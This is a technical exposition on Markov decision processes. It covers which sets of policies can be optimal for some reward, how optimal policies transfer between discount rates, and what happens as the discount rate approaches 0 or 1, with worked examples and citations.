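An agent can ignore dominated profiles and still act optimally, because Turner and colleagues prove that every reward function has at least one non-dominated profile among its optimal ones. If several profiles tie, a slight change to the reward can break the tie, and a small enough change doesn't make any other profile optimal. The remaining profile is non-dominated because it is uniquely optimal for the changed reward, and it was already optimal for the original. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses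 a similar step, adding an extra reward too small to make a suboptimal policy outperform the optimal ones. Turner and colleagues suggest that considering only non-dominated profiles may make it faster to calculate optimal values for many reward functions in one environment.

### Which sets of policies can be optimal together

With reward on state–action pairs, a set of deterministic policies can be exactly the set of optimal policies if and only if it consists of all policies that choose from a fixed set of allowed actions in each state. The condition is necessary because any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal. It is sufficient because we can give each allowed action a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) extends this description to randomised policies, which are optimal if they randomise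 only among optimal actions.

With two states and two actions, there are 3 × 3 = 9 such sets, out of 15 non-empty sets of policies. The country has 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 such sets, out of about 134 million. The rule doesn't depend on γ, so the sets are the same at every discount rate.

Many different rewards give the same optimal set. A formula in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) covers all of the rewards that make a given policy optimal, and it adapts easily to sets. Choose any number V(s) for each state and let

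r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

for the allowed actions. For every other action, subtract some positive amount from this expression. V is then the optimal value function, and the amounts subtracted are the losses g(s,a). In the two-state example, let V be 2 in both states and subtract 1 for staying. At γ = 1/2, the agent earns 1 for moving and 0 for staying, which is the reward that made alternating uniquely optimal.

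The optimal profiles for a reward form a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge, a higher-dimensional side or the whole polytope. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) uses this description for an agent whose losses change from one episode to the next, and *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) works out the faces from the parameters of the model. If the agent in the two-state example starts at x or y with equal probability, the four policies have different profiles, which form the corners of a quadrilateral. Its four corners, four edges and interior correspond to the nine possible optimal sets. Each edge joins the profiles of two policies that differ in only one state.

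Policies at opposite corners cannot be the only optimal ones, because the diagonals of a quadrilateral cross. Here they cross at a point that gives, for every reward on pairs,

½·V(go to x) + ½·V(go to y) = ¾·V(stay put) + ¼·V(alternate),

where each V is the policy's expected value from the random start. If going to x and going to y are both optimal, the left side equals the largest possible value. Staying put and alternating must then reach that value too.

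If reward depends only on the state, even fewer sets of policies can be optimal. This example has only three: going to x alone, going to y alone, and all four policies.

### Finding a reward for a set of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the same question for a designer who knows which policies are acceptable and wants a reward that makes exactly those optimal. The paper treats γ as part of the environment and compares policies by their value from one start state. Its main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. No reward makes only these two optimal, whatever γ and the transition probabilities are. If both are optimal and both reach the second state, then both actions are optimal in both states, so all four policies tie. If one of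 them never reaches the second state, changing its action there gives an unacceptable policy with the same value.

The same problem arises in more natural tasks. A designer might want an agent on a grid to pick one of four directions and always move in it. Each of the four actions is then acceptable in every cell, but most combinations of actions across cells are not. Abel and colleagues point out that no reward can express this task.

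Under a weaker requirement, every acceptable policy must beat every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies need not tie. This helps when, for example, only the policy that always takes the second action is unacceptable. The other three can't be exactly the optimal set, but rewarding the first action in both states puts all three ahead of it. The weaker requirement doesn't help with the main counterexample in the two-state environment, because the two values on the left of the equation for the crossing diagonals can't both exceed both values on the right.

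To test a given set, Abel and colleagues use a linear programme in which the rewards are the unknowns. They first calculate the profiles of the acceptable policies and of the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. They then solve for a reward that gives all acceptable policies the same value and makes that value exceed every fringe policy's by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. The rewards must be bounded, since otherwise scaling them up could make ε arbitrarily large. If the largest ε is positive, the programme has produced a suitable reward; otherwise, none exists.

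Only the fringe needs checking because an agent can improve any suboptimal policy one state at a time until it is optimal. If such a path leads from an unacceptable policy into the acceptable set, it must pass through a fringe policy at least as good as the one it started from. An acceptable policy that beats every fringe policy therefore beats all other unacceptable policies too. With 4 states and 3 actions there are 81 policies, but each has only 4 × 2 = 8 neighbours. In larger problems, checking only the fringe avoids many comparisons, and the test runs in polynomial time for a given list of acceptable policies. The proof bounds the number of neighbours by the number of actions, which omits the number of states, but the conclusion still holds.

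Abel and colleagues then estimated how often a random set passes. Their standard environment had 4 states, 3 actions, random transition probabilities and γ = 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied six features one at a time: the number of actions, the number of states, γ, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed. They drew 200 sets for each data point. In nearly all cases, some sets failed. More sets passed under the weaker requirement than under the strict one, and fewer passed when the sets were larger or their policies differed more. They warn that such trends may depend on the environment.

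For reward on pairs, the rule of independent choices explains these trends and gives exact numbers. Suppose there are 4 states and 3 actions, and the agent reaches every state whatever its policy. Two policies can then be the whole optimal set only if they differ in exactly one state. Each policy has 8 such neighbours among the 80 others, so a random pair of policies qualifies with probability 1/10. Three policies must agree in all but one state and use all three actions there. Only 108 of the 85,320 possible triples qualify, or about 1 in 790. Under the strict requirement, varying γ does not change these figures. The weaker requirement also involves the ranking of suboptimal policies, which the rule does not cover.

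The choice between reward on states and reward on state-action pairs matters when the agent may face more than one environment. Abel and colleagues describe two environments, each with two states, in which the actions have opposite effects. In the first environment, the first action keeps the agent where it is and the second moves it to the other state. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. The acceptable policies take the first action in state 1 and the second action in state 2, so the agent ends up in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second. No single reward on states works in both, because it would have to favour state 1 in the first environment and state 2 in the second. A reward of 1 for the acceptable actions does work in both, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for reward on pairs.

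*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that defining the states differently can resolve the counterexample. For example, if the state records which action the agent took in the other place, the reward can be higher for doing the opposite. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) instead considers several reward functions at once. Suppose a policy is acceptable when its value under each reward function is below a given limit. Every deterministic policy's profile is a corner, so each unacceptable profile is uniquely optimal for some reward on pairs. Setting the limit for that reward just below the profile's value excludes that profile and no other. With enough reward functions, a designer can therefore single out any set of profiles, including the two in the counterexample when all four policies have different profiles.

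## Why the policies optimal for some reward are the same at every rate between 0 and 1

A lower discount rate can change what an agent does, but a suitable change of reward can always undo the effect. Suppose an agent in state s can go either to x or to h, and h leads to y. Once the agent reaches x or y, it stays there forever, receiving 1 at every step in x or 2 at every step in y. The reward at s and h is 0. This is the earlier example of a, b and c under new names, so the agent goes to x when γ is below 1/2 and to h when γ is above 1/2.

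At γ = 0.9, x is worth 10 and y is worth 20. That makes h worth 0.9·20 = 18 and s worth 0.9·18 = 16.2. At γ = 0.1, the same rewards make x worth about 1.11 and h only 0.22, so the agent chooses x. With the new rewards in this table, however, the impatient agent chooses h:

| State | Old reward | Value at γ = 0.9 | New reward | Value at γ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | 0 | 16.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 + 0.1·18 = 16.2 |
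| x | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9/0.9 = 10 |
| h | 0 | 18 | 16 | 16 + 0.1·20 = 18 |
| y | 2 | 20 | 18 | 18/0.9 = 20 |

The new rewards reproduce all four values, and with them the agent's choice.

### The transfer result

Turner and colleagues prove that this is always possible. Let V* be the optimal value function of a reward R at γ, and let γ* be any other rate strictly between 0 and 1. Define

R′(s) = V*(s) − γ* · max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′).

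Moving the last term to the other side gives

V*(s) = R′(s) + γ* · max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′),

which is the Bellman equation for R′ at γ*. That equation has only one solution, so V* is also the optimal value function of R′ at γ*. With reward on states and a positive discount rate, a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy for the optimal value function. Both problems have the same V*, so they have the same optimal policies:

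Π*(R′,γ*) = Π*(R,γ).

The equality holds even when several policies tie for optimal, and it holds in both stochastic and deterministic environments. The proof requires γ* to be below 1 so that the Bellman equation has a unique solution, and above 0 so that the agent's actions affect its value.

To see what R′ does, replace V*(s) in its definition with R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′). This gives

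R′(s) = R(s) + (γ − γ*) · max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′).

If γ* is lower than γ, R′ gives some reward earlier to make up for the heavier discounting. At h, the next state has a value of 20, which the patient agent discounts to 18 and the impatient agent to 2, so R′ adds the missing 16 on arrival at h.

In the other direction, R′ subtracts reward in advance. At γ = 0.1, the agent goes to x under the old rewards. To make an agent with γ* = 0.9 do the same, the formula sets the rewards to −8/9 at s, 1/9 at x, −16/9 at h and 2/9 at y. This agent still values y twice as highly as x, but the negative reward at h now outweighs the difference.

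If reward attaches to state–action pairs, the correction can depend on the action:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ − γ*) Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′).

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) uses this formula to speed up learning, because agents usually need less data when γ is low. Anyone who knows V* has already solved the original problem, so the paper replaces V* with a guess and proves a bound on the resulting loss. If the guess is within ε of V* in every state, an agent that solves the new problem perfectly loses at most ε·(1−γ*)²/(1−γ)² in the original one. For a move from 0.9 to 0.1 the bound is 81ε, so a large reduction in γ needs an accurate guess.

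A guess can still help if it orders the states well. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues used the values of an agent that moves at random as the guess. With it, planning at γ = 0.45 recovered the behaviour that is optimal at γ = 0.9. They also tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, raising the discount rate back to its original level during training. The agents generally learned faster, although the gain was small on one task, and on another the method may have settled on a worse solution.

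*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) applies the same correction to tasks with a deadline, where the value of a state depends on how much time is left. In its example, an agent acts for two steps and can collect either 0.5 twice in the same state or 0 and then 2. It prefers the second option when γ is above 1/3. To make an agent with γ* = 0.1 choose as if it did not discount at all, the formula raises the first 0.5 to 0.95 and leaves the second 0.5 unchanged, because nothing follows it. The rewards for the other option become 1.8 and 2. The same state now has a different reward at each step. Without a deadline, V* does not depend on the time step, so R′ doesn't either.

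### Policies that are greedy for some V

The proof uses nothing about V* except that it assigns a number to each state. Choose any numbers V(s) and any γ strictly between 0 and 1, and let

R(s) = V(s) − γ · max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

V then solves the Bellman equation for R, so the optimal policies for R are exactly those that are greedy for V. Conversely, the optimal policies for any reward are exactly those that are greedy for its optimal value function V*. So the possible optimal policy sets at γ are exactly the sets of policies greedy for some V. Since the definition of "greedy" doesn't depend on γ, the collection of possible sets is the same at every rate between 0 and 1.

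*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* adds that two different reward functions never have the same optimal values at the same γ. So at any given γ, each reward function has exactly one V, and each V comes from exactly one reward function. Changing γ changes which reward function goes with which V, but the set of possible Vs stays the same.

This also explains how one reward function's optimal policies can change while the collection stays the same. V is a point in a space with one dimension per state. Two actions in a state tie where they lead to equal expected values of V, and these ties form borders that divide the space into regions. The regions depend only on the transition probabilities. For a fixed reward, V* moves through the space as γ rises, and the optimal policy set changes when V* enters or leaves a border. In the example, the only border is V(x) = V(h). With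 the old rewards, V(x) = 1/(1−γ) and V(h) = 2γ/(1−γ), so V* crosses the border at γ = 1/2. At a touching point, V* reaches a border and returns to the same side.

The country from the first section has three levels and therefore three numbers to choose. Apart from ties, only their order matters:

| Order of the values | At High | At Medium | At Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High > Medium > Low | heavy | heavy | heavy |
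| Medium above both others | light | moderate | heavy |
| Low > Medium > High | light | light | light |
| High > Low > Medium | heavy | heavy | light |
| Low > High > Medium | heavy | light | light |

At every γ between 0 and 1, only these five of the 27 policies are uniquely optimal for some reward on states. Ties add six more optimal sets, one for each of the five borders between neighbouring regions and one for the case where all levels have equal value. That makes 11 possible optimal sets, compared with 343 when the reward can depend on the investment. Of the six policies that were optimal for net income at various rates, only light investment everywhere and heavy investment everywhere appear in the table. The other four were optimal because of the costs of investing.

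Under either kind of reward, an agent can choose any optimal action in each state, or randomize among them, and its policy will still be optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of rock paper scissors, where no reward function makes playing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would then be optimal too. With reward on states, a single V must also account for the optimal actions in every state.

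### A test for unique optimality

To find out whether a policy π is uniquely optimal for some reward on states, we can look for numbers V(s) that satisfy

Σ [p(s′|s,π(s)) − p(s′|s,a)] V(s′) > 0

for every state s and every action a whose transition probabilities differ from those of π(s). These inequalities are linear in V, so a linear programme can solve them. It keeps every V(s) between −1 and 1 and makes the smallest left-hand side as large as possible. If the result is positive, π is uniquely optimal for the reward constructed from V. For the country, each policy requires six inequalities in three unknowns.

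*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derives the weaker condition, with ≥ in place of >. It follows *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, which characterises all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Any constant V satisfies the weak condition, so the test needs strict inequalities. If we write the condition in terms of the reward, using V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, then γ appears in every inequality. But I − γP is invertible, so a suitable R exists exactly when a suitable V does.

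For example, V = 0 at High, 1 at Medium and 0 at Low passes the test for the second policy in the table. Only the reward depends on the discount rate:

| Discount rate | Reward at High | Reward at Medium | Reward at Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.075 | 0.9 | −0.06 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.48 |

When the test fails, there is a short proof that no solution exists. By a theorem Paul Gordan published in 1873, a finite list of strict inequalities of this kind either has a solution or has non-negative weights, not all 0, that make the weighted sum of the left-hand sides 0 for every V. Both cannot be true, because if some V were a solution, every left-hand side would be positive there, and so would the weighted sum.

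For any policy with moderate investment at High, let d be V(High) − V(Medium). Moderate investment beats heavy investment there only if −d/2 > 0, and beats light investment only if d/4 > 0. Adding the first left-hand side to twice the second gives 0, so the two inequalities can't both hold. This rules out all nine such policies at every discount rate.

The weights can also combine conditions from different states. Heavy investment at High and moderate investment at Medium can each be part of a uniquely optimal policy, but not of the same one. Heavy investment beats moderate investment at High only if d/2 > 0, and moderate investment beats heavy investment at Medium only if −3d/5 > 0. Adding these inequalities with weights of 6 and 5 gives the contradiction 0 > 0.

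The transfer result also means that being able to choose γ between 0 and 1 doesn't help a reward designer meet the strict requirement of Abel and colleagues, that exactly the acceptable policies be optimal. If a reward meets this requirement at one rate, the transferred reward meets it at any other rate in that range. This is because a policy is optimal from the start state exactly when it takes optimal actions in every state it reaches, and transferring the reward changes neither the optimal actions nor the reachable states.

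### Dominated profiles at different discount rates

Changing γ changes a policy's state-visitation profile, but not whether that profile is dominated. Turner and colleagues prove this using a reward R′ that has the same optimal policies at γ* as R has at γ. Suppose that π is uniquely optimal from s for R at γ. We can assume that π is also optimal from every other state, because its actions in states it never reaches from s do not affect its profile. It is then optimal for R′ at γ*. Now suppose that another policy does equally well from s for R′ at γ*. We can make that policy optimal from every state by changing its actions only in states it never reaches from s. It then belongs to Π*(R′,γ*), and so to Π*(R,γ). It must therefore tie with π at γ, which is possible only if it behaves like π from s. So no policy that behaves differently from s can match π at γ*, and the profile of π is non-dominated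 there too. The same proof works if the agent starts in a random state.

In the two-state example, the profile of alternating changes with γ but is always a weighted average of the profiles of staying at x and moving to y for good. The weights are γ/(1+γ) on staying and 1/(1+γ) on moving. They go from 1/3 and 2/3 at γ = 1/2 to 9/19 and 10/19 at γ = 0.9 but are never negative, so alternating is dominated at every γ between 0 and 1.

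However, dominated profiles can coincide at particular rates. Suppose the agent has a third action at x, which keeps it there or moves it to y with equal probability. If it always takes this action at x and stays at y once it gets there, its profile is the same as for alternating between x and y at γ = 1/2, but at no other rate between 0 and 1. A non-dominated profile never coincides with the profile of a policy that behaves differently, because it would then not be uniquely optimal at that rate.

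We can therefore look for dominated profiles at whatever discount rate makes the calculation easiest, and discard the policies that produce them.

### What the result does not cover

The transferred reward depends on γ*, and the same policy may not be optimal for it at other rates. For example, the rewards with a penalty of 16/9 at h, under which a patient agent goes to x, have this effect at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.95, because their optimal policy changes at γ = 17/18 ≈ 0.944. The optimal policy for the old rewards still changes at γ = 1/2. The result concerns the set of policies that are optimal for some reward, and doesn't limit how often the optimal policies for a particular reward change.

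R′ also depends on the transition probabilities, since they determine V*. Suppose h led to a dead end with reward 0 instead of to y. An agent with γ = 0.9 and the old rewards would then go to x, but an agent with γ = 0.1 and the new rewards would still go to h, because it would receive the 16 on arrival. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward changes that preserve the optimal policies for any transition probabilities, but these leave γ fixed. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step.

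The ranking of suboptimal policies may also change. By going to x instead of h, the patient agent loses 0.9·(18 − 10) = 7.2, but the impatient agent loses only 0.1·(18 − 10) = 0.8, even though all the optimal values are the same. In general, when reward depends on the state, the loss from a single mistake shrinks in proportion to γ, and the losses from later mistakes shrink further.

This can reverse the ranking of two suboptimal policies. Suppose an agent chooses between states A, B and C, whose optimal values are 10, 7 and 9. It can stay at A, B leads to A, and at C it can stay or go to A. Going to B and then A involves one mistake of size 3, which loses 3γ in value. Going to C and staying there involves a mistake of size 1 at every step, for a total loss of γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the losses are 2.7 and 9, so B is better. At γ = 0.1 they are 0.3 and about 0.11, so C is better. The transfer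 result therefore does not settle what happens under Abel and colleagues' weaker requirement, which lets acceptable policies differ in value.

Finally, the reward has to be free to vary. It can still be limited to a range, because we can shift and scale R′ to fit any range, which changes its optimal values but not its optimal policies. For example, dividing the new rewards in the first table by 18 gives 0.8 at s, 0.5 at x, about 0.89 at h and 1 at y. Turner and colleagues use the same step to show that a non-dominated profile is uniquely optimal for some reward within any given range.

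Limiting rewards to a range does matter if some of them are fixed. If s and h must have reward 0, x must have reward 1 and y can have reward at most 2, then no permitted reward function makes h the better choice at any γ below 1/2. The range also matters if the best choice must be better than the others by a fixed margin. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.1, all values lie between 0 and 10/9, so a single mistake cannot reduce the value by more than 1/9.

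Requiring the reward to have a particular form can have the same effect. In the earlier example of the gamble and the sure route, suppose that only the goal state may have a nonzero reward. The designer can then choose the size of that reward, but no positive value makes the sure route optimal when γ is below 1/2. The transferred reward would also be positive at the intermediate state on the sure route, which this form does not allow.

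Restricting rewards to a short list of values can prevent a policy from being uniquely optimal at some discount rates, even when restricting them to a range does not. Add a state t to the first example, from which the agent can go straight to x or y, and consider the policy that goes to h from s and to x from t. It is uniquely optimal when V(h) > V(x) > V(y). If rewards can be any numbers from 0 to 2, then rewards of 2 at h, 1−γ at x and 0 at y satisfy this condition at every γ, because they make h worth 2, x worth 1 and y worth 0. If the only permitted rewards are 0, 1 and 2, only the combination of 2 at h, 1 at x and 0 at y can work. It makes h worth 2 and x worth 1/(1−γ), so it works only when γ is below 1/2. Abel and colleagues show that such lists also make rewards harder to find. Their linear programme requires rewards that can take any value, and they prove that a version of the design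 problem with finitely many permitted values is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method for it is known.

An observer who knows the environment also needs restrictions of this kind to infer anything about γ from optimal behaviour. If the reward could be any function on states, every rate between 0 and 1 would explain the behaviour equally well.

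## What happens as the discount rate reaches 0

Optimal policies can transfer from one discount rate to another only if both rates are above 0. At γ = 0, only immediate reward counts, so every policy is optimal if reward depends only on the current state. If reward also depends on the action, a policy is optimal when it takes an action with the highest immediate reward in every state.

The set of optimal policies can be very different at a discount rate slightly above 0 than at 0. With the yearly yield as the reward, all 27 of the country's policies are optimal at γ = 0. At γ = 0.001, the differences in value are tiny, but only heavy investment everywhere is optimal, because it gives the highest expected yield next year from every level.

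Π*(R,γ) changes only finitely often, so it is the same set at every rate between 0 and the first change point above 0. This set is the limit of Π*(R,γ) as γ falls to 0. As at a change point, every policy in the limit is also optimal at γ = 0, but some policies that are optimal at γ = 0 may not be in the limit. Feinberg and He call 0 a regular point only if the limit equals Π*(R,0). When reward depends only on the state, the two sets are equal only if all policies are equally good at every γ.

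Turner and colleagues attach reward to states, so the set of policies that are optimal at exactly 0 would be the same for every reward function. They therefore define Π*(R,0) as the limit of Π*(R,γ) as γ approaches 0, which keeps the agent's preference for states with high reward. They adjust values for a similar reason. As γ approaches 0, V*(s) approaches R(s), which the agent cannot control. Subtracting R(s) and dividing by γ gives a quantity that approaches the best expected reward one step ahead.

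### How the limit breaks ties

The expected rewards at successive steps have weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. When γ is small enough, the first difference between two policies' expected rewards outweighs all later differences combined. The comparison works like alphabetical order, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same.

Feinberg and He turn this into a procedure. In each state, keep the actions with the highest immediate reward, and call that reward r₀(s). Among these actions, keep those with the highest expected r₀ at the next state, and call that maximum r₁(s). Continue with

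rₙ(s) = max Σ p(s′|s,a) rₙ₋₁(s′),

where the maximum is over the actions that remain in s. With reward on states, the immediate reward eliminates nothing, so the first real comparison is between expected rewards one step ahead.

The procedure needs at most |S| − 1 rounds after the comparison of immediate rewards. By then the remaining policies have the same expected reward at each of the first |S| steps, and therefore at every later step. The number of arithmetic operations is at most proportional to |S|² times the number of state–action pairs, even though the number of policies can be exponential in |S|.

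For example, suppose an agent chooses once between three paths, which all end in a state with reward 0:

| Path | Reward 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | 3 steps ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 3 | 1 | 100 |

At γ = 0, all three paths are optimal. In the limit, the rewards one step ahead tie, and the rewards two steps ahead eliminate green, despite the 100 that would follow. The last column then decides in favour of blue. Counted from the first payment, green is ahead of blue by

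−γ + 99γ²,

so blue is optimal only up to γ = 1/99. At γ = 0.02, the agent already prefers green.

Descriptions of the limit that mention only the first reward are therefore incomplete. Turner and colleagues describe optimal policies at γ = 0 as greedily maximising next-state reward, which all three paths do. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, state that maximising immediate reward is optimal when the interest rate is high enough (γ is close enough to 0), because rewards in the first period then dominate later ones. This is correct if only one action in each state has the highest immediate reward, but if several tie, some of them may be suboptimal at every small positive γ.

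### How far the limit extends

Feinberg and He use the rewards and transition probabilities to compute a discount rate up to which the policies that remain are optimal. To derive a simple version of their bound, let C be the smallest gap between a remaining action and an eliminated one in any state and round, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest r₀(s).

In every state, V* lies between the lowest r₀ divided by 1−γ and the highest r₀ divided by 1−γ. The lower limit holds because an agent that always maximises immediate reward gets at least the lowest r₀ at each step. Suppose two actions first differ in their expected reward n steps ahead. The better one gains at least γⁿC there, and can lose at most γⁿ⁺¹D/(1−γ) afterwards. It is therefore better overall whenever C > γD/(1−γ), or

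γ < C/(C + D).

For the three paths, C = 1 and D = 100, so the bound is 1/101, just below the true change point at 1/99. If D = 0, the bound is 1, and the policies that maximise immediate reward are optimal at every γ. This agrees with the earlier result that a problem has no change points if the best immediate reward is the same in every state.

The bound is often loose, but Hordijk and colleagues show how to find the exact rate when one policy maximises immediate reward. They start with this policy and lower the interest rate until a different action becomes equally good in some state. The loss from switching to another action is a ratio of polynomials, so this happens at the first root of a numerator.

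Their example is Ronald Howard's taxicab problem, in which a driver works in three towns and has two options in each:

| Town | Option | Immediate reward | Chance of going to towns 1, 2, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cruise | 8 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 1 | wait at a stand | 2.75 | 1/16, 3/4, 3/16 |
| 2 | cruise | 16 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 2 | wait at a stand | 15 | 1/16, 7/8, 1/16 |
| 3 | cruise | 7 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
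| 3 | wait at a stand | 4 | 1/8, 3/4, 1/8 |

Cruising has the highest immediate reward everywhere. The smallest gap is 1, in town 2, and the best immediate rewards range from 7 to 16, so cruising is optimal at least up to γ = 1/10. To find the exact rate, let V be the value of always cruising. Waiting once in town 2 costs 1 immediately but makes it more likely that the driver stays in the town with the best fares. The net loss is

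1 − γ · 7/16 · (2V(2) − V(1) − V(3)) = (4 − 28.75γ)/(4 + γ),

which reaches 0 at γ = 16/115 ≈ 0.139. Waiting in the other two towns is still worse at that rate, so this is the first change point.

Small discount rates also make planning easier. Feinberg and He prove that, for all positive γ below a computable rate, a planner can find an optimal policy by looking at most |S| steps ahead. They give an example that needs all |S| steps. If a small loss is acceptable, looking one step ahead is enough when γ is small enough.

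### Uniquely optimal policies survive

When reward depends only on the state, every policy that is uniquely optimal at some γ between 0 and 1 meets the earlier condition of being strictly greedy for some V. A short derivation shows that each of these policies can still be uniquely optimal as γ approaches 0.

Let π be strictly greedy for V, and set the reward to R = V, which is what the transfer formula gives when γ* = 0. The current reward is the same for every action, so actions first differ in the expected value of V one step ahead, which π strictly maximizes in every state. As a result, π is uniquely optimal at every positive γ below C/(C + D).

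The limit also adds no uniquely optimal policies, because a policy that is uniquely optimal in the limit is also uniquely optimal at small positive discount rates. The derivation also works for a single starting state if we consider only the states that π reaches from there. The non-dominated profiles therefore belong to the same policies in the limit as at any γ between 0 and 1.

For the country, V = 2 at High, 0 at Medium and 1 at Low makes heavy investment at High and Medium and light investment at Low strictly greedy. The expected values of V one step ahead are:

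| Level now | Heavy | Moderate | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The smallest gap is 0.4, at Low, and the largest and smallest values differ by 2, so with R = V the policy is uniquely optimal at least up to γ = 1/6. It remains uniquely optimal up to γ = 5/8. Above that rate, a country at Low does better by giving up its reward of 1 and climbing through Medium to High.

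### Some ties do not survive

Sets of optimal policies that contain ties can disappear in the limit. Suppose that s leads to a or b, that a leads only to x and b only to y, and that t leads to x or y. Once the agent reaches x or y, it stays there forever. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between a and b at s but strictly prefers x to y at t.

This combination is possible at any single γ between 0 and 1. With rewards of 1 at x, 0 at y, 0 at a and γ/(1−γ) at b, both choices at s have the same value, while x is better than y. The reward at b is 1 when γ = 1/2 and 1/99 when γ = 0.01.

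But no reward function produces this combination on a whole interval of rates, which also has a short derivation. Indifference at s requires

R(b) − R(a) = γ/(1−γ) · (R(x) − R(y)).

The left side does not depend on γ, while γ/(1−γ) rises with γ. The equation can therefore hold throughout an interval only if R(x) = R(y), and then the agent is indifferent at t too. Any set in the limit must be optimal on an interval just above 0, so this one cannot be in the limit. If R(b) is at all higher than R(a), a sufficiently impatient agent chooses b. If the two rewards are equal, the agent chooses a because of the higher reward at x.

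At each γ between 0 and 1, this environment has 3 × 3 = 9 possible optimal sets, because at each of s and t the agent can prefer either option or be indifferent. Only seven of these remain possible in the limit as γ approaches 0, which rules out the two that combine indifference at s with a strict preference at t.

The country loses two of its 11 sets in the same way. In one, all investments tie at Low, but heavy investment is strictly best at High and Medium. In the other, all investments tie at High, but light investment is strictly best at Medium and Low. Each set requires two levels to have equal value when only one of them gives direct access to the best level, and this equality can't hold throughout an interval of discount rates.

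If the reward depends on both the state and the action, any set of policies that can be made optimal at a positive discount rate can also be made optimal at γ = 0, because the earlier method of rewarding only the allowed actions still works.

### When short-sighted choices are optimal at every rate

In some environments, an agent never needs to plan more than one step ahead, however patient it is. *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Sobel, 1981) gives three main conditions for this. First, each reward is the sum of a term for the state and a term for the action, K(s) + L(a). Second, the transition probabilities depend on the action but not on the state. Third, the agent can repeat the solution of the one-step problem forever.

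The first two conditions work together. An action affects its own term now and the state term at the next step, but nothing later except the choice of available actions. The agent can therefore give each action the score

L(a) + γ Σ p(s′|a) K(s′).

The value of any plan is K at the starting state plus the discounted sum of these scores. If the action with the highest score is always available, repeating it forever is optimal.

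This solution may still depend on γ. Suppose a farmer chooses each year between planting nothing, a small crop that costs 1 and brings in 3 the next year, and a large crop that costs 2 and brings in 5. The scores are 0, −1 + 3γ and −2 + 5γ. Planting nothing is best when γ is below 1/3, the small crop is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and the large crop is best above 1/2. Each score is a straight line in γ, so once a steeper line crosses above another, it stays above it. With k actions that are always available, the optimal policy can therefore change at most k − 1 times as γ increases.

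With reward on states, L(a) is 0 and the score is γ times the expected reward at the next state, so changing γ doesn't change which action scores highest. If every state offers the same actions with the same transition probabilities, maximising the expected reward one step ahead is therefore optimal at every γ between 0 and 1. The earlier environment in which every state leads to every state in one step is a deterministic case of this.

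*A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"* shows by example that Sobel's assumptions about repeating the solution are slightly too weak, and proposes stronger ones that make one-step solutions optimal from every starting state. A one-step solution can fail when the starting state does not offer the best action, because the available action with the highest score may lead to states that don't offer it either. A patient agent may then do better by choosing a lower-scoring action that leads to a state where the best action is available.

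Later work extends the idea to other kinds of problems. *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models* (Sobel, 1990) gives further conditions and applies them to aquaculture harvesting and to competition between firms that advertise. *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* covers problems in which multiplying the state by a positive number multiplies the reward by a fixed power of that number, with examples from investment and revenue management. These problems need states that can be scaled, such as an amount of capital, so they generally fall outside the finite setting.

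## What happens as the discount rate reaches 1

Without discounting, the value of a policy would be the sum of all its future rewards, which is usually infinite. A country that always invests heavily at High nets 8 billion a year forever, and one that always invests moderately at Medium nets 5 billion. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them cannot show that 8 a year is better than 5. In other cases the running total never settles. If the rewards are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, it alternates between 1 and 0.

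The most common replacement is the average reward per step,

g(s) = lim (1/T) · E[sum of the first T rewards], as T → ∞, starting from s.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) traces this criterion to Ronald Howard's 1960 work. The limit exists for every policy in a finite problem. A policy is average-optimal if its g is the highest from every state. For the two countries, g is 8 and 5, respectively.

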